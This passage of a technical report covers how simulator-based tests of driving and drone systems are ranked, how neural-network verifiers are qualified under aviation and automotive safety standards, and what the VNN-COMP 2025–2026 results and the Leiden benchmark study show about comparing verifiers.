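The drone competitions are more recent. The references in *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs* (2026) list a drone track at the SBFT workshop in 2024 and at both SBFT and ICST in 2025 and 2026. One of the 2024 entries, DeepHyperion-UAV, is a drone version of an existing generator, so a tool can be adapted to a new vehicle. Simulated drone tests have the same weaknesses as driving tests. *SensoDat* notes that their outcomes differ between simulation and reality and from one simulation to the next.

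Controlled studies show more directly how much a ranking depends on the setup. The next table, from the MultiSim study, gives the share of the search budget that each method used before finding its first confirmed failure, so lower is better. DAVE-2 is a convolutional network, ViT is a vision transformer, and TCP also receives the planned route.

| Simulators used in the search | DAVE-2 | ViT | TCP |
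|---|---|---|---|
| BeamNG | 26% | 51% | 80% |
| Udacity | 23% | 45% | 59% |
| Donkey | 22% | 37% | 74% |
| BeamNG and Donkey | 40% | 34% | 41% |
| BeamNG and Udacity | 56% | 60% | 31% |
| Udacity and Donkey | 35% | 57% | 31% |

For DAVE-2, every simulator used alone was faster than every pair of simulators, while the reverse was true for TCP. The results varied a lot between runs, and many of the differences are not statistically significant. Still, a competition that used only one of these networks could have ranked either method first, depending on which network it used.

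The quality of the failures changed just as much. The third simulator confirmed 99% of the failures that BeamNG and Donkey found together for DAVE-2, but only 25% of those for TCP. When BeamNG was paired with Udacity, the third simulator confirmed 55% for DAVE-2 and 80% for TCP.

Changing the scenario alone can reverse the ranking of testing methods. The SimFusion trials included a method that predicts a test's score and skips the simulation when the prediction looks reliable. In the braking scenario, it found 164 confirmed failures per search, compared with 76 for the detailed simulator alone. In the cut-in scenario, with the same driving system and simulator, it found 88, compared with 129.

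### What standard formats and shared interfaces have solved

Shared formats have made some of the work of moving a tool between simulators much easier. ASAM, a standards organisation for the car industry, publishes OpenDRIVE, a format for road layouts, and OpenSCENARIO, a format for what the other vehicles and pedestrians do. A generator that writes these formats can describe a cut-in once, and every simulator that reads them can use the same description.

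Shared software helps with the rest of the loop. OpenSBT, the framework behind both MultiSim and SimFusion, keeps the search, the simulator and the score separate, so a team can replace one without rewriting the others. The ICST competition defined a small interface through which the organisers' program sends tests to a tool and receives its selection. Each tool came in a Docker container, so entrants could use any programming language.

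Simulators can produce different verdicts even when they run the same scenario. In the FrenetiX trial, the MultiDrive tool kept scenarios consistent between the simple and the detailed simulator, but their verdicts differed for more than a third of the scenarios. A scenario file can fix the speed and path of a car that cuts in, but the simulator determines the camera images, how well the tyres grip and when each command takes effect.

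The formats also describe road traffic. A team with a drone could keep OpenSBT's search algorithm, but it would still have to define the obstacles, connect the flight controller and choose a score. It would then have to fly some of the passing and failing scenarios with a real drone to learn how far to trust the simulator's results.

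## Qualifying a tool for safety evidence

A certification authority may give no credit to a verifier's result even when the result is correct. The average-pooling bug in auto_LiRPA led α,β-CROWN to report ten false properties as proven, and the output looked the same as it does for a true property. An assessor therefore needs to know what would happen if the tool were wrong and why it is likely to be right. Tool qualification is the process of showing this for a particular use of a tool.

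Aviation has detailed rules for qualifying tools. Manufacturers normally follow DO-178C to get airborne software approved, together with DO-330 for tool qualification and DO-333 for formal methods. Part 8 of ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, covers confidence in tools.

### When a tool needs qualification

In *Are You Qualified For This Position?*, Cofer (2015) explained aviation's tool qualification rule to formal-methods researchers. A team must qualify a tool if it uses the tool to eliminate, reduce or automate a step that certification requires and nobody verifies the tool's output.

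A team that runs a verifier only to find faults early does not have to qualify it, because the team does not use the results as safety evidence. Qualification matters mainly for "proven" verdicts, since the team can check counterexamples itself.

Qualification also applies to only one project. According to *A Concept for a Qualifiable (Meta)-Modeling Framework Deployable in Systems and Tools* (2021), the tool's user carries the full responsibility, although a supplier can help with a qualification kit of requirements, user instructions and test reports. MathWorks tells customers in *DO Qualification Kit (for DO-178 and DO-254)* that buying the kit does not "prequalify" a tool. If one manufacturer has qualified a verifier for a flight controller, another company would therefore have to qualify it again, though it could reuse much of the paperwork.

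### The criteria and levels in DO-178C

DO-178C gives each piece of software a level, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety. It also has three criteria for tools:

- Criterion 1 covers tools whose output becomes part of the airborne software, such as code generators. An error in the tool can put a fault into the aircraft.
- Criterion 2 covers verification tools that could miss a fault and whose results the team also uses to justify skipping other work, such as tests that the tool does not perform itself.
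- Criterion 3 covers verification tools that could miss a fault but replace only the activity they automate.

The criterion and the software level together determine the tool qualification level (TQL). TQL-1 is the strictest.

| | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1 | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Criterion 2 | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Criterion 3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

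The requirements change most between TQL-4 and TQL-5. According to Cofer, a tool at TQL-1 to TQL-4 must satisfy essentially the same objectives as the safety-critical software itself. At TQL-5, the user provides all the evidence by writing down what the tool has to do in the project and running tests to show that it does.

A training framework such as PyTorch seems to meet criterion 1, because the weights it produces end up in the aircraft. At Level A that would require TQL-1, which is hardly realistic for a large library that changes constantly. The team can instead leave the framework unqualified and verify the network it produces. But then the verifier and the tests are the only protection against faults in the training code, so an assessor has more reason to examine them closely.

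### A false proof under DO-178C

Suppose a small network must warn of a collision whenever an obstacle is straight ahead, less than 200 metres away and getting closer. A verifier reports this property as proven, but a bug made it miss a narrow band of speeds at which the network gives no warning. The team trusts the proof and drops its tests for this requirement, so no later step would catch the fault.

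The verifier's output does not become part of the airborne software, so criterion 1 does not apply. The tool falls under criterion 2 because it could miss a fault and the team used its result to justify dropping tests. If the network is Level A software, the tool therefore needs TQL-4. *Dissimilar tools* (Pothon, 2015) gives almost the same example for criterion 2, a proof tool whose results justify leaving out certain tests.

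If the team had kept its tests and used the proof only in place of its own analysis of the network, criterion 3 would apply. TQL-5 would then be enough because the team would be relying on the tool for less, although the bug would be just as serious.

This choice probably determines whether a team can qualify a research verifier. TQL-4 requires data from the tool's development, and Pothon notes that users may struggle to get this data even for commercial tools. A university group that wrote its verifier for a competition is unlikely to have it. Keeping the tests takes time, but it lets the team qualify the verifier without that data.

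The team also has to state which DO-178C objective the proof satisfies. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) treats the trained network as low-level requirements, the detailed design from which programmers normally write code. A proof would then help to show that the low-level requirements comply with the high-level ones. Cofer describes using a model checker for this purpose on the logic that switches a flight guidance system between modes. Even with a qualified verifier, though, the network's weights still could not be traced to individual requirements.

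### The same case under ISO 26262

Part 8 of ISO 26262 rates each use of a tool in two ways. Tool impact is TI1 if the team can argue that a malfunction could neither introduce an error into a safety-related item nor fail to detect one. Otherwise it is TI2. Tool error detection describes how confident the team can be of preventing or detecting the malfunction and its wrong output: TD1 means high confidence, TD2 medium and TD3 anything lower. The two ratings give the tool confidence level (TCL):

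| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

The numbers run the opposite way from aviation's. TCL1 requires no qualification, and TCL3 is the most demanding.

The collision-warning verifier failed to detect an error, so its tool impact is TI2. No later step would have caught the false proof, so its tool error detection is TD3. Together, these ratings give a tool confidence level of TCL3.

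Here, unlike in DO-178C, the rating depends partly on how likely a later step is to expose the mistake. Keeping the tests could therefore improve the rating, but only if they would probably find the fault. The hidden counterexamples that Zhou and colleagues examined in detail were, on average, less than 0.001 from inputs that the network classified correctly. Ordinary tests would almost certainly miss such narrow faults.

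ISO 26262 offers four ways to qualify a tool: experience from earlier use, an assessment of how it was developed, validation of the tool itself, and development according to a safety standard. For a tool at tool confidence level 3 (TCL3) and ASIL D, the most serious hazard grade, it highly recommends validation and development according to a safety standard. A research verifier was not developed to a safety standard, so validation is the only highly recommended method left.

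*Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) follows this route for an existing formal verification tool. The team treated the tool as a black box and ran it on a set of test cases. They argue that a subset of the possible cases is sufficient because the aim is to show that the tool is accurate.

### Adding a proof checker or a second verifier

An independent proof checker changes the ISO 26262 result the most. With one, the verifier must write out a proof for every "proven" verdict, and the team accepts the verdict only if a separate program confirms the proof. The false collision property has no valid proof, so the checker should reject any proof the verifier produces for it. The team can then argue for TD1, which lowers the verifier to TCL1.

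The checker now needs its own classification. If it wrongly accepts a proof, a fault can go undetected, so its impact is TI2. A cautious assessor might put it at TCL3, but the checker is much easier to validate than a whole verifier because it only does arithmetic on a finished proof.

In aviation, the team can qualify the checker instead of the verifier. The credit claimed is the same, so a Level A team that drops its tests would still need TQL-4, but the checker is a much smaller program, and its developers could realistically produce the records.

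A second verifier helps less. If the team accepts only properties that both tools prove, it can argue for TD1 or TD2, depending on how independent the tools are. TD2 gives TCL2, but the team would gain little from this at ASIL D, where the standard recommends the same methods for TCL2 as for TCL3. The team would also lose every property on which either tool timed out.

For Level A and B aviation software under criterion 2, Pothon suggests that two sufficiently different tools qualified at TQL-5 could replace one at TQL-4. Two unqualified tools would get no credit together, because neither has any on its own. This is Pothon's own view, and an aviation software forum that discussed the question could not agree, so a team should ask its certification authority before relying on it.

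Pothon counts two tools as different only if they share no code, such as libraries. Even two tools written in the same scripting language may not qualify, because they share an interpreter. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT would not qualify because they share auto_LiRPA. A PyTorch-based verifier paired with Marabou, which is written mostly in C++, would be more likely to qualify, provided the two do not read the ONNX file with the same library.

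The table summarises the options for the collision-warning network.

| Arrangement | DO-178C, Level A | ISO 26262 |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier alone, tests dropped | TQL-4 | TCL3 |
| Verifier alone, tests kept | TQL-5 | TCL3, or TCL2 if the tests would probably expose the fault |
| Verifier and proof checker, tests dropped | Verifier unqualified, checker at TQL-4 | Verifier at TCL1, checker classified separately |
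| Two different verifiers, tests dropped | Both at TQL-5, according to Pothon | TCL1 or TCL2 |

### NASA's trial with Kind 2

DO-333 has allowed formal proofs as certification evidence since 2011, but few formal-methods tools had been qualified when NASA decided to investigate whether qualification was feasible. NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330* describes a study from 2014 to 2016 in which Rockwell Collins and the University of Iowa simulated the qualification of Kind 2, an open-source model checker. A model checker checks whether a model of a system, such as the mode logic of an autopilot, can reach a state that breaks a requirement.

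The team tried two approaches, which Wagner, Cofer and colleagues (2017), in *Formal Methods Tool Qualification*, report together. For the first, they produced a qualification package for Kind 2 itself. The survey *ESBMC* (2026), about a verifier for conventional software, lists what DO-330 requires in such a package:

- a document that defines what the tool should do and where its coverage ends
- a plan for verifying the tool
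- a process for reporting and resolving anomalies
- configuration management, so that developers use only the qualified version

In the second approach, the team had Kind 2 write a certificate, a proof that a separate program can check, and studied whether they could qualify that checker instead of Kind 2. Kind 2's *Proof Certificates* explains that most model checkers give a counterexample when a property fails but no evidence when it holds, which is unsatisfactory because model checkers are complex programs.

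The certificate contains a proof of the property and a proof that Kind 2 translated the model correctly. Without the translation proof, the checker could accept a valid proof about a mistranslated model.

A qualification package takes a lot of human work, but once it exists, new proofs require no more of it. Certificates need much less human work, but the computer has to generate and check one for every property, which is practical only if the certificates stay small or simple. The two years of the study also included a survey of existing tools and their obstacles, so they are a poor guide to how much effort a company would need to qualify one tool.

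NASA also paid for a parallel study, led by Kestrel Technology, that simulated the qualification of the model checker Java PathFinder and the static analyser CodeHawk. The study also looked at chains of tools, where one tool's output is the next one's input.

Several obstacles were more practical than mathematical. According to the summary of a 2015 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German computer-science centre, most avionics developers do not know which formal tool suits which problem, and few practising engineers understand what soundness means. Tinelli (2015), in *Issues, Challenges and Opportunities in the Qualification of Formal Method Tools*, adds that these tools are complex, error-prone and often dependent on other groups' tools.

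According to Cofer, researchers tend to think that qualifying a verification tool requires more assurance than it does. DO-333 requires evidence that the underlying method is sound, typically peer-reviewed papers, but not a proof that the program implements the method correctly. Tool qualification addresses errors in the program, and at TQL-5 it does so through requirements and tests. A developer could therefore prove deep theorems about a tool and still lack the documents that an assessor needs.

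### What carries over to network verifiers

A TQL-5 package for a network verifier could follow the same pattern. Its central requirement might be that, for ONNX files with fully connected layers, ReLU and at most ten inputs, the tool reports "proven" only if no allowed input breaks the output condition. The tests would use properties with known answers, such as the hidden counterexamples of Zhou and colleagues or the logic formulas in SAT ReLU.

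A narrow requirement makes qualifying a tool manageable. For example, a team can leave average pooling out of the requirement, and skip testing that code, when its network doesn't use it. If the network does use average pooling, the tests should include overlapping windows, which auto_LiRPA handled incorrectly. The tests have to cover the operators, sizes and kinds of property in the project, so general-purpose test sets would not be enough.

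Evidence that a method is sound is hard to supply because many papers prove linear bounds sound in exact arithmetic, while verifiers calculate with rounded numbers. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) concludes from the methods used on critical software that soundness should cover floating-point calculations. A verifier without protection against rounding errors may not meet this standard, even if its code is correct. Sampling, as in SobolBox, could not count as a sound method.

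Network verifiers also depend on other software, as Marabou does on Gurobi. A team qualifying a verifier has to fix the version of every dependency, including PyTorch, the ONNX library and the graphics drivers, and test the verifier with those exact versions.

Freezing the tool versions conflicts with the pace of research. *ESBMC* warns that a tool may need to be qualified again after each release that changes its capabilities. A team that qualified a verifier in 2025 would have to repeat at least part of the work to use the faster 2026 version. Keeping the old version seems safer, but the team then has to watch for newly discovered bugs and decide whether they affect its proofs.

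Kind 2's translation proof is harder to reproduce for ONNX models. Kind 2 reads models in a language with precise rules, so "translated correctly" has an exact meaning. ONNX lacks such rules, so a certificate can show only that the verifier analysed one interpretation of the file. The planned ONNX subset for safety-related use would help.

Human assessors also have to understand the evidence. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) describes a verifier for the monitoring framework Copilot that can display every step it had to prove, with a plain-language description. One step might show that a value in the specification equals the matching value in the C program. These descriptions are useful because the steps correspond to things an engineer recognises. A proof about a network may consist of a million cases such as "neuron 412 is off and neuron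 87 is on", and describing each one would not help the assessor. The assessor will probably have to trust a checker for those cases and concentrate on the property, the input limits and the conversion to physical units.

Experience from the railways suggests that a tool with academic roots can complete this process. *Who watches the watchers* (Bendisposto, 2014) summarises the validation of ProB, which Siemens began using in 2009 to check data for railway systems. The railway standard EN 50128 puts ProB in class T2, for tools that can miss a defect in the software but cannot introduce one. This class requires documentation and validation. For class T3, which covers tools whose output can contribute to the software, ProB's developers planned a second toolchain to check the first.

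Testing tools need the same scrutiny when a team uses their results as safety evidence. *Industrial-Strength Model-Based Testing* (2013) argues that tools which generate and run tests automatically must be qualified, because an error in the tool could hide an error in the product, and it reports that RT-Tester has been qualified. A tool that overstates test coverage could lead a team to stop testing too early. A simulator is harder to qualify than either of these tools, because the team has to show that a test passed in simulation would also pass on the real vehicle, and a simulator with no software bugs can still model tyre grip incorrectly.

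### Guidance on tools for machine learning

Regulators are still working out how to approve learned components. The second issue of EASA's concept paper on machine learning, published in 2024, covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. It sets out objectives that applicants can already use, but describes itself as neither definitive nor detailed guidance. EASA planned to add ways of meeting the objectives as industry standards and research projects such as MLEAP progressed. In November 2025, it began consulting on its first proposed rules for trustworthy AI in aviation, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which are not binding until EASA adopts them.

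Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024) found in *ML meets aerospace* that EASA's concept paper names advanced methods of compliance but lacks detailed instructions for satisfying its objectives. They applied it to a small system that recognises which lamp is connected to an aircraft computer from the lamp's electrical behaviour. The system met key objectives, but many others did not apply because EASA had written them with human users in mind.

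The American regulator, the FAA, instead gathers experience with individual applicants before it writes guidelines. Luettig and colleagues describe a framework that supports this. An applicant proposes its own argument that the intended behaviour is right, that the system implements it, and that nothing else in the system does unacceptable harm. A team could use a proof from a network verifier in such an argument, but would still have to explain why the verifier is reliable.

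SAE and the European body EUROCAE are jointly developing an industry standard, ARP6983/ED-324, which was still in preparation in November 2024. Its first version was to focus on supervised learning, in which the network learns from labelled examples, and on less critical uses. It would therefore leave out the Level A case above, where a proof would be most valuable.

ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, on AI safety in road vehicles, in December 2024. It complements ISO 26262 and has a chapter on confidence in the frameworks and tools used to develop AI models. A team still has to work out what a wrong verdict from its own verifier could cause and who would notice the error.

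There appears to be no public example of a qualified neural-network verifier. This is weak evidence that none exists, because qualification happens inside individual projects and companies have little reason to publish the documents. But Luettig and colleagues reported in 2024 that commercial aircraft contained no AI components, so commercial aircraft projects would have had no learned component to certify and no reason to qualify a verifier.

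## What competitions and benchmark studies show

Teams that need a verifier can compare tools in two main ways. The VNN-COMP competition runs every entrant on the same problems, with settings chosen by each tool's developers. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification* (König, Bosman and colleagues, Leiden University, 2024) reports tests of eight verifiers with their default settings, as a new user would run them. One tool came first on almost every problem set in the latest competition, but the Leiden study found no tool that was best everywhere.

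### The 2026 results

The organisers presented the latest results in Lisbon in July 2026. Thirteen tools competed in the regular track, which had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 properties in total. The scores, machines and licences below come from Ladner and colleagues. The third column shows the number of benchmarks for which their detailed results list each tool.

| Tool | Score | Benchmarks with results | Properties solved | Machine | External licence |
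|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 24 | 3,164 | GPU | Gurobi, for some benchmarks |
| vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 24 | 3,108 | GPU | Gurobi |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 24 | 2,679 | GPU | Closed source, free for academic research |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 22 | 2,637 | GPU | Gurobi |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 19 | 1,991 | GPU | MATLAB |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 13 | 1,776 | GPU | MATLAB |
| Bright | 1,000.5 | 11 | 2,048 | GPU | Gurobi |
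| n2v | 984.5 | 20 | 1,677 | GPU | None |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 16 | 1,551 | CPU | None |
| ACT | 650.3 | 11 | 1,558 | GPU | Gurobi, optional |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 12 | 1,378 | CPU | Gurobi, optional |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 11 | 559 | CPU | None |
| Agate | 0 | 17 | 254 | GPU | None |

A company may have to pay for Gurobi or MATLAB even when the verifier is free. n2v, a first-time entrant, is a Python successor to NNV that does not need a MATLAB licence.

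### How the scoring works

Each team chooses one of three Amazon cloud machines that cost about the same to rent. One has 64 virtual processors and no GPU, another has 32 and a GPU, and the third has 8 and an older GPU. No team chose the third machine in 2025 or 2026.

On each benchmark, the organisers give a tool 10 points for each correct answer and subtract 150 for each incorrect one. They divide the total by the best tool's total and multiply by 100, counting a negative total as zero. The final score is the sum over all benchmarks, so the maximum in 2026 was 2,400.

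The results on safeNLP, the sentence-classification benchmark, show how much the penalty matters:

| Tool | Correct | Incorrect | Points | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,080 | 0 | 10,800 | 100 |
| SobolBox | 203 | 0 | 2,030 | 18.8 |
| nnenum | 841 | 54 | 310 | 2.9 |
| NeuralSAT | 963 | 86 | −3,270 | 0 |

NeuralSAT answered 89% of the properties correctly but scored zero. If it had returned "unknown" for the other 86, it would have earned 89.2 points here and finished third overall, about one point ahead of PyRAT. Some of these 86 results may be reported violations that lacked a valid counterexample, rather than false verdicts.

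Every benchmark has the same weight, whatever its size. The cersyve benchmark has 12 properties and safeNLP has 1,080, so one cersyve property counts as much as 90 from safeNLP. This is how Bright could solve more properties than NNV and CORA but finish behind both.

A benchmark score of 100 means only that no other tool did better. α,β-CROWN received 100 on the traffic-sign benchmark for finding counterexamples to 36 of the 45 properties, and no tool proved any of the other nine. vibecheck found 22 counterexamples, and that difference of 14 accounts for 39 of the 65 points between first and second place in the whole competition.

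### The 2025 results

The 2025 competition used the same points and choice of machines, with 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. Eight teams submitted tools, but one withdrew during the evaluation. The scores below, from Kaulen and colleagues, use the stricter of that year's two rules for accepting counterexamples.

| Tool | Score | Regular benchmarks entered | Machine | External licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
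| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 16 | GPU | Gurobi, for some benchmarks |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 16 | GPU | Gurobi |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 15 | CPU | Closed source |
| CORA | 987.2 | 14 | GPU | MATLAB |
| NNV | 796.4 | 15 | GPU | MATLAB |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 11 | CPU | Gurobi, optional |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 9 | CPU | None |

Scores from different years are not comparable, because the benchmarks change and each score depends on how well the best rival did. A tool can also fall in rank without getting worse. NeuralSAT dropped from second to fourth with the same version of its code, after vibecheck entered and PyRAT's developers moved their tool to a machine with a GPU.

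### Tuning and the choice of benchmarks

Developers can adapt their tools to the benchmarks before the competition. *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) set 8 May as the deadline for new benchmarks and 30 June for the final tool scripts, which left more than seven weeks for tuning. VNN-COMP asks benchmark proposers to generate the properties from a random seed, so developers may not know which images they will face, but they do know the networks and the kind of property.

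NNV's developers say they tailor their method to each benchmark, while NeuralSAT's developers say their tool needs no tuning. A company that runs both tools with default settings might therefore see a smaller gap between them than the ranking suggests, or the reverse order. The organisers list reducing tuning among their ideas for future competitions.

A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of the participants vote for it, and the extended track if it gets at least one vote but less than half. A team has little reason to vote for a benchmark that its tool cannot read, so the regular track probably favours kinds of network that many tools already accept.

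Participants also propose many of the benchmarks. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 in the 2026 regular track, but this doesn't explain its win, because its tool had the top score on all of the other 17 and missed it on three of the seven.

Six of the nine people who wrote the 2026 competition report belong to teams that entered a tool. This overlap is hard to avoid in a small field, and it makes the public record of results more important.

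### What a missing result means

A tool scores zero on a benchmark if its developers did not enter it, if it could not read the network, or if it ran out of time on every property. The detailed results omit tools that timed out on every property, so readers cannot tell these cases apart. For example, CORA and nnenum are missing from the CIFAR-100 results, but according to their developers' lists, only CORA was entered.

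An engineer with a CIFAR-100 classifier could learn from CORA's failure but not from nnenum's absence. The same distinction between failure and absence applies to VGG-16, the largest network in the competition. ACT entered this benchmark but has no result, whereas α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties.

Missing benchmarks also lower the total scores of specialised tools. Bright, for example, averaged 91 points on its 11 benchmarks, and only α,β-CROWN (98) and vibecheck (95) averaged more on the benchmarks where they have results. Bright's average somewhat overstates its performance, because its developers could leave out benchmarks that did not suit it. Still, it is a much stronger candidate for a convolutional ReLU network than one would expect from its rank. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, it solved 70% of the properties, more than PyRAT or NeuralSAT.

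### Benchmarks filtered for difficulty

Benchmark authors often remove easy properties so that the results separate the stronger tools. The CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and vision-transformer benchmarks leave out properties that a basic linear-bound method can prove. SuperSimple, which relies on such methods, proved no properties in any of the three. However, it solved 149 of 150 properties on a malware-classification benchmark, so a simple tool can be enough for some applications.

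The clearest example of filtering is the set of six image classifiers on which α,β-CROWN had timed out on about 5% of 60,000 properties. The author built the competition benchmark by sorting these properties by α,β-CROWN's running time. He then took ten per network:

- two that took up to 10 seconds
- two that took 10 to 100 seconds
- three that took 100 to 1,000 seconds
- three that had timed out

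Timeouts therefore make up 30% of the benchmark instead of 5%. α,β-CROWN solved about 95% of the original properties but only 63% of the selected ones, partly because the competition allowed less time. An engineer cannot treat either figure as the chance of success on a new network without knowing how similar its properties are to those tested.

Filtering can also hide false proofs, such as Marabou's in the vision-transformer benchmark in 2023. In 2026 ACT reported proving all 200 properties in this benchmark, while the next best tool, α,β-CROWN, proved 123. Ladner and colleagues do not explain the difference. ACT may use a much better method for these networks, but it gave ten incorrect results on other benchmarks, so its transformer proofs need independent confirmation. Excluding these proofs would not change any tool's place in the ranking.

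A related weakness in the scoring is that the competition awards points for a verdict without checking how the tool reached it. SobolBox, for example, received full marks on two benchmarks, LinearizeNN and the two-level lattice networks, with 79 "proven" results. Those verdicts may all be right, but they come from sampling and are not proofs.

### What the scores leave out about speed

The competition gives no bonus for speed. On the first ACAS Xu property in the 2026 results, PyRAT needed about 2 seconds and NNV about 98, and both earned 10 points. A team that checks a network once may not care about the difference, but it would matter to a team that repeats the checks after every training run.

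The organisers also extend each tool's time limit to allow for its start-up time, which ranged from 0.9 seconds for nnenum to 10.9 seconds for ACT. Starting a tool separately for each of 1,000 small properties would add 15 minutes with nnenum and about three hours with ACT.

Comparing CPU and GPU tools is harder still. König and colleagues point out that a CPU tool can check a different property on each processor core, while a GPU tool normally uses the whole GPU for one property. If a CPU tool takes 60 seconds per property on one core and a GPU tool takes 2 seconds, a 64-core machine would check 64 properties in about 60 seconds, and the GPU would take 128 seconds. In a competition that runs one property at a time, the GPU tool would appear 30 times faster. VNN-COMP's organisers are considering a mode in which tools receive many properties at once.

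### What the competition has made easier

Developers used to choose both the benchmarks and the competing tools for their own evaluations. According to König and colleagues, they often tested a new verifier on a few networks they had created for the purpose, and it was often unclear why they had picked particular tools for comparison. Several developers could therefore claim that their tool was the best, even though no one had compared the tools directly.

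VNN-COMP has changed this. All entrants read the same ONNX and VNN-LIB files, and each team must supply scripts that automatically install its tool and any licences. The organisers publish the result for every property and the scoring scripts, which gives readers the data they need to criticise the ranking. Most of the figures in the preceding paragraphs about missing results and averages come from this record.

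In 2026 the organisers also released their evaluation platform, which anyone can install on their own server. It runs each tool in a Docker container through the same steps as the official competition. They intended it for developers who want to test an entry, but a company could probably use it to compare verifiers on its own networks.

The competition also shows whether tools can handle newer kinds of property. All 24 regular benchmarks came with a VNN-LIB 2.0 version, and four of the six extended benchmarks existed only in that format. One of those four benchmarks tests monotonicity on ACAS Xu networks. α,β-CROWN, vibecheck, PyRAT and NNV each found counterexamples to all 50 properties, and CORA to 47. These results show that five tools can search for violations of monotonicity without an engineer building a joined network by hand. Every property in the set was false, so the benchmark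 didn't test whether the tools can prove monotonicity.

Judging by its name, another benchmark compares ACAS Xu networks that have the same structure but different weights. α,β-CROWN proved 46 of its 50 properties and refuted the other four. PyRAT solved 40, vibecheck 38 and CORA 32. No other tool has a result, so an engineer who wants to compare a network before and after retraining has few tools to choose from.

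### The Leiden study

The Leiden study used 79 image classifiers from public repositories, 41 trained on MNIST digits and 38 on CIFAR-10 pictures. König and colleagues tested each network's local robustness on 100 pictures. Their main analysis allows each pixel to change by up to 0.012, or about three grey levels. The study used about 16 years of CPU time and one year of GPU time.

They chose complete verifiers that had finished in the top five of the 2021 or 2022 competition or that DNNV supported. Five ran on CPUs (BaB, Marabou, Neurify, nnenum and VeriNet) and three on GPUs (α,β-CROWN, BaDNB and MN-BaB). The table, based on figures in König's thesis, shows how many properties at least one tool in each group solved.

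| Activation function | Pictures | Properties | Solved by a CPU tool | Solved by a GPU tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | MNIST | 2,500 | 1,913 | 2,308 |
| ReLU | CIFAR-10 | 2,500 | 972 | 2,364 |
| Tanh | MNIST | 600 | 556 | 319 |
| Tanh | CIFAR-10 | 600 | 0 | 497 |
| Sigmoid | MNIST | 600 | 581 | 307 |
| Sigmoid | CIFAR-10 | 600 | 0 | 547 |

The GPU tools did better than the CPU tools on ReLU networks, as the competition results would suggest. For tanh and sigmoid networks, which group did better depended on the image dataset. VeriNet was the only CPU tool that supported tanh. It solved far more of the tanh properties on MNIST than α,β-CROWN and MN-BaB did together, but none of those on CIFAR-10.

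The study covers only local robustness of image classifiers, and its tools date from around 2022. It also checked verdicts less rigorously than VNN-COMP. Some tools did not return counterexamples by default, and when tools disagreed, the study appears to have counted the property as proven. Some "solved" properties may therefore have the wrong verdict.

### Measuring how much a tool adds

Two tools that each solve 80% of a benchmark could together solve anywhere from 80% to all of it, depending on how much their results overlap. If they solve the same properties, a team gains little from installing both. König and colleagues found that strong tools differed in which properties they solved, both in their own study and in the 2022 competition. In that year's category for fully connected networks, the verifiers nnenum and PeregriNN both did well, but each solved many properties that the other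 did not.

One of the two measures is a tool's marginal contribution, which is the number of properties that a set of tools would no longer solve if that tool were removed. Suppose there are five properties. Tool A solves properties 1 to 4, B solves 1 to 3, and C solves only 5. Removing A leaves property 4 unsolved, removing B leaves none unsolved, and removing C leaves property 5 unsolved, so their marginal contributions are 1, 0 and 1.

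This makes B look worthless, although it solves three of the five properties. Without A, B would still solve three of A's four properties. The Shapley value, a measure from game theory, accounts for this overlap. It is the average number of new properties a tool solves when the tools are added one at a time, taken over every possible order.

| Order | Added by A | Added by B | Added by C |
|---|---|---|---|
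| A, B, C | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| A, C, B | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| B, A, C | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| B, C, A | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| C, A, B | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| C, B, A | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1 |

A shortcut for this kind of problem is to give each property one point and split it equally among the tools that solve it. Only A and B solve properties 1 to 3, so they get 1.5 points each. A gets another point for property 4, and C gets one for property 5.

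The best choice depends on how many tools the team can install. A is the best choice if it can install only one. If it can install two, A and C together solve all five properties, even though C solves the fewest on its own and has the lowest Shapley value. A and B, the top two in a conventional ranking, together solve only four.

Both measures depend on which other tools are in the comparison. Adding an exact copy of C would reduce C's marginal contribution from 1 to 0 and its Shapley value from 1 to 0.5. This matters for verifiers because several share code, and new versions often resemble old ones.

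### What a portfolio could gain

A team can combine complementary tools in a portfolio. The simplest kind runs all of them on the same property and stops when one returns an answer. This gives the answer as soon as the fastest tool finishes, but uses computing time on the others. Another kind runs only the tool that is predicted to do best. A model trained on earlier results makes the prediction from features of the problem. This saves computing time, but the prediction may be wrong.

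The Leiden results suggest that a portfolio of tools could help a lot when the tools run with default settings, especially for a team that verifies several kinds of network. There is much less to gain in the tuned conditions of VNN-COMP 2026. Excluding ACT's unconfirmed transformer proofs, a team that knew in advance which tool would solve the most properties on each regular benchmark would have solved only one more property than by using α,β-CROWN throughout. The difference comes from TinyImageNet, where vibecheck solved 178 properties and α,β-CROWN solved 177.

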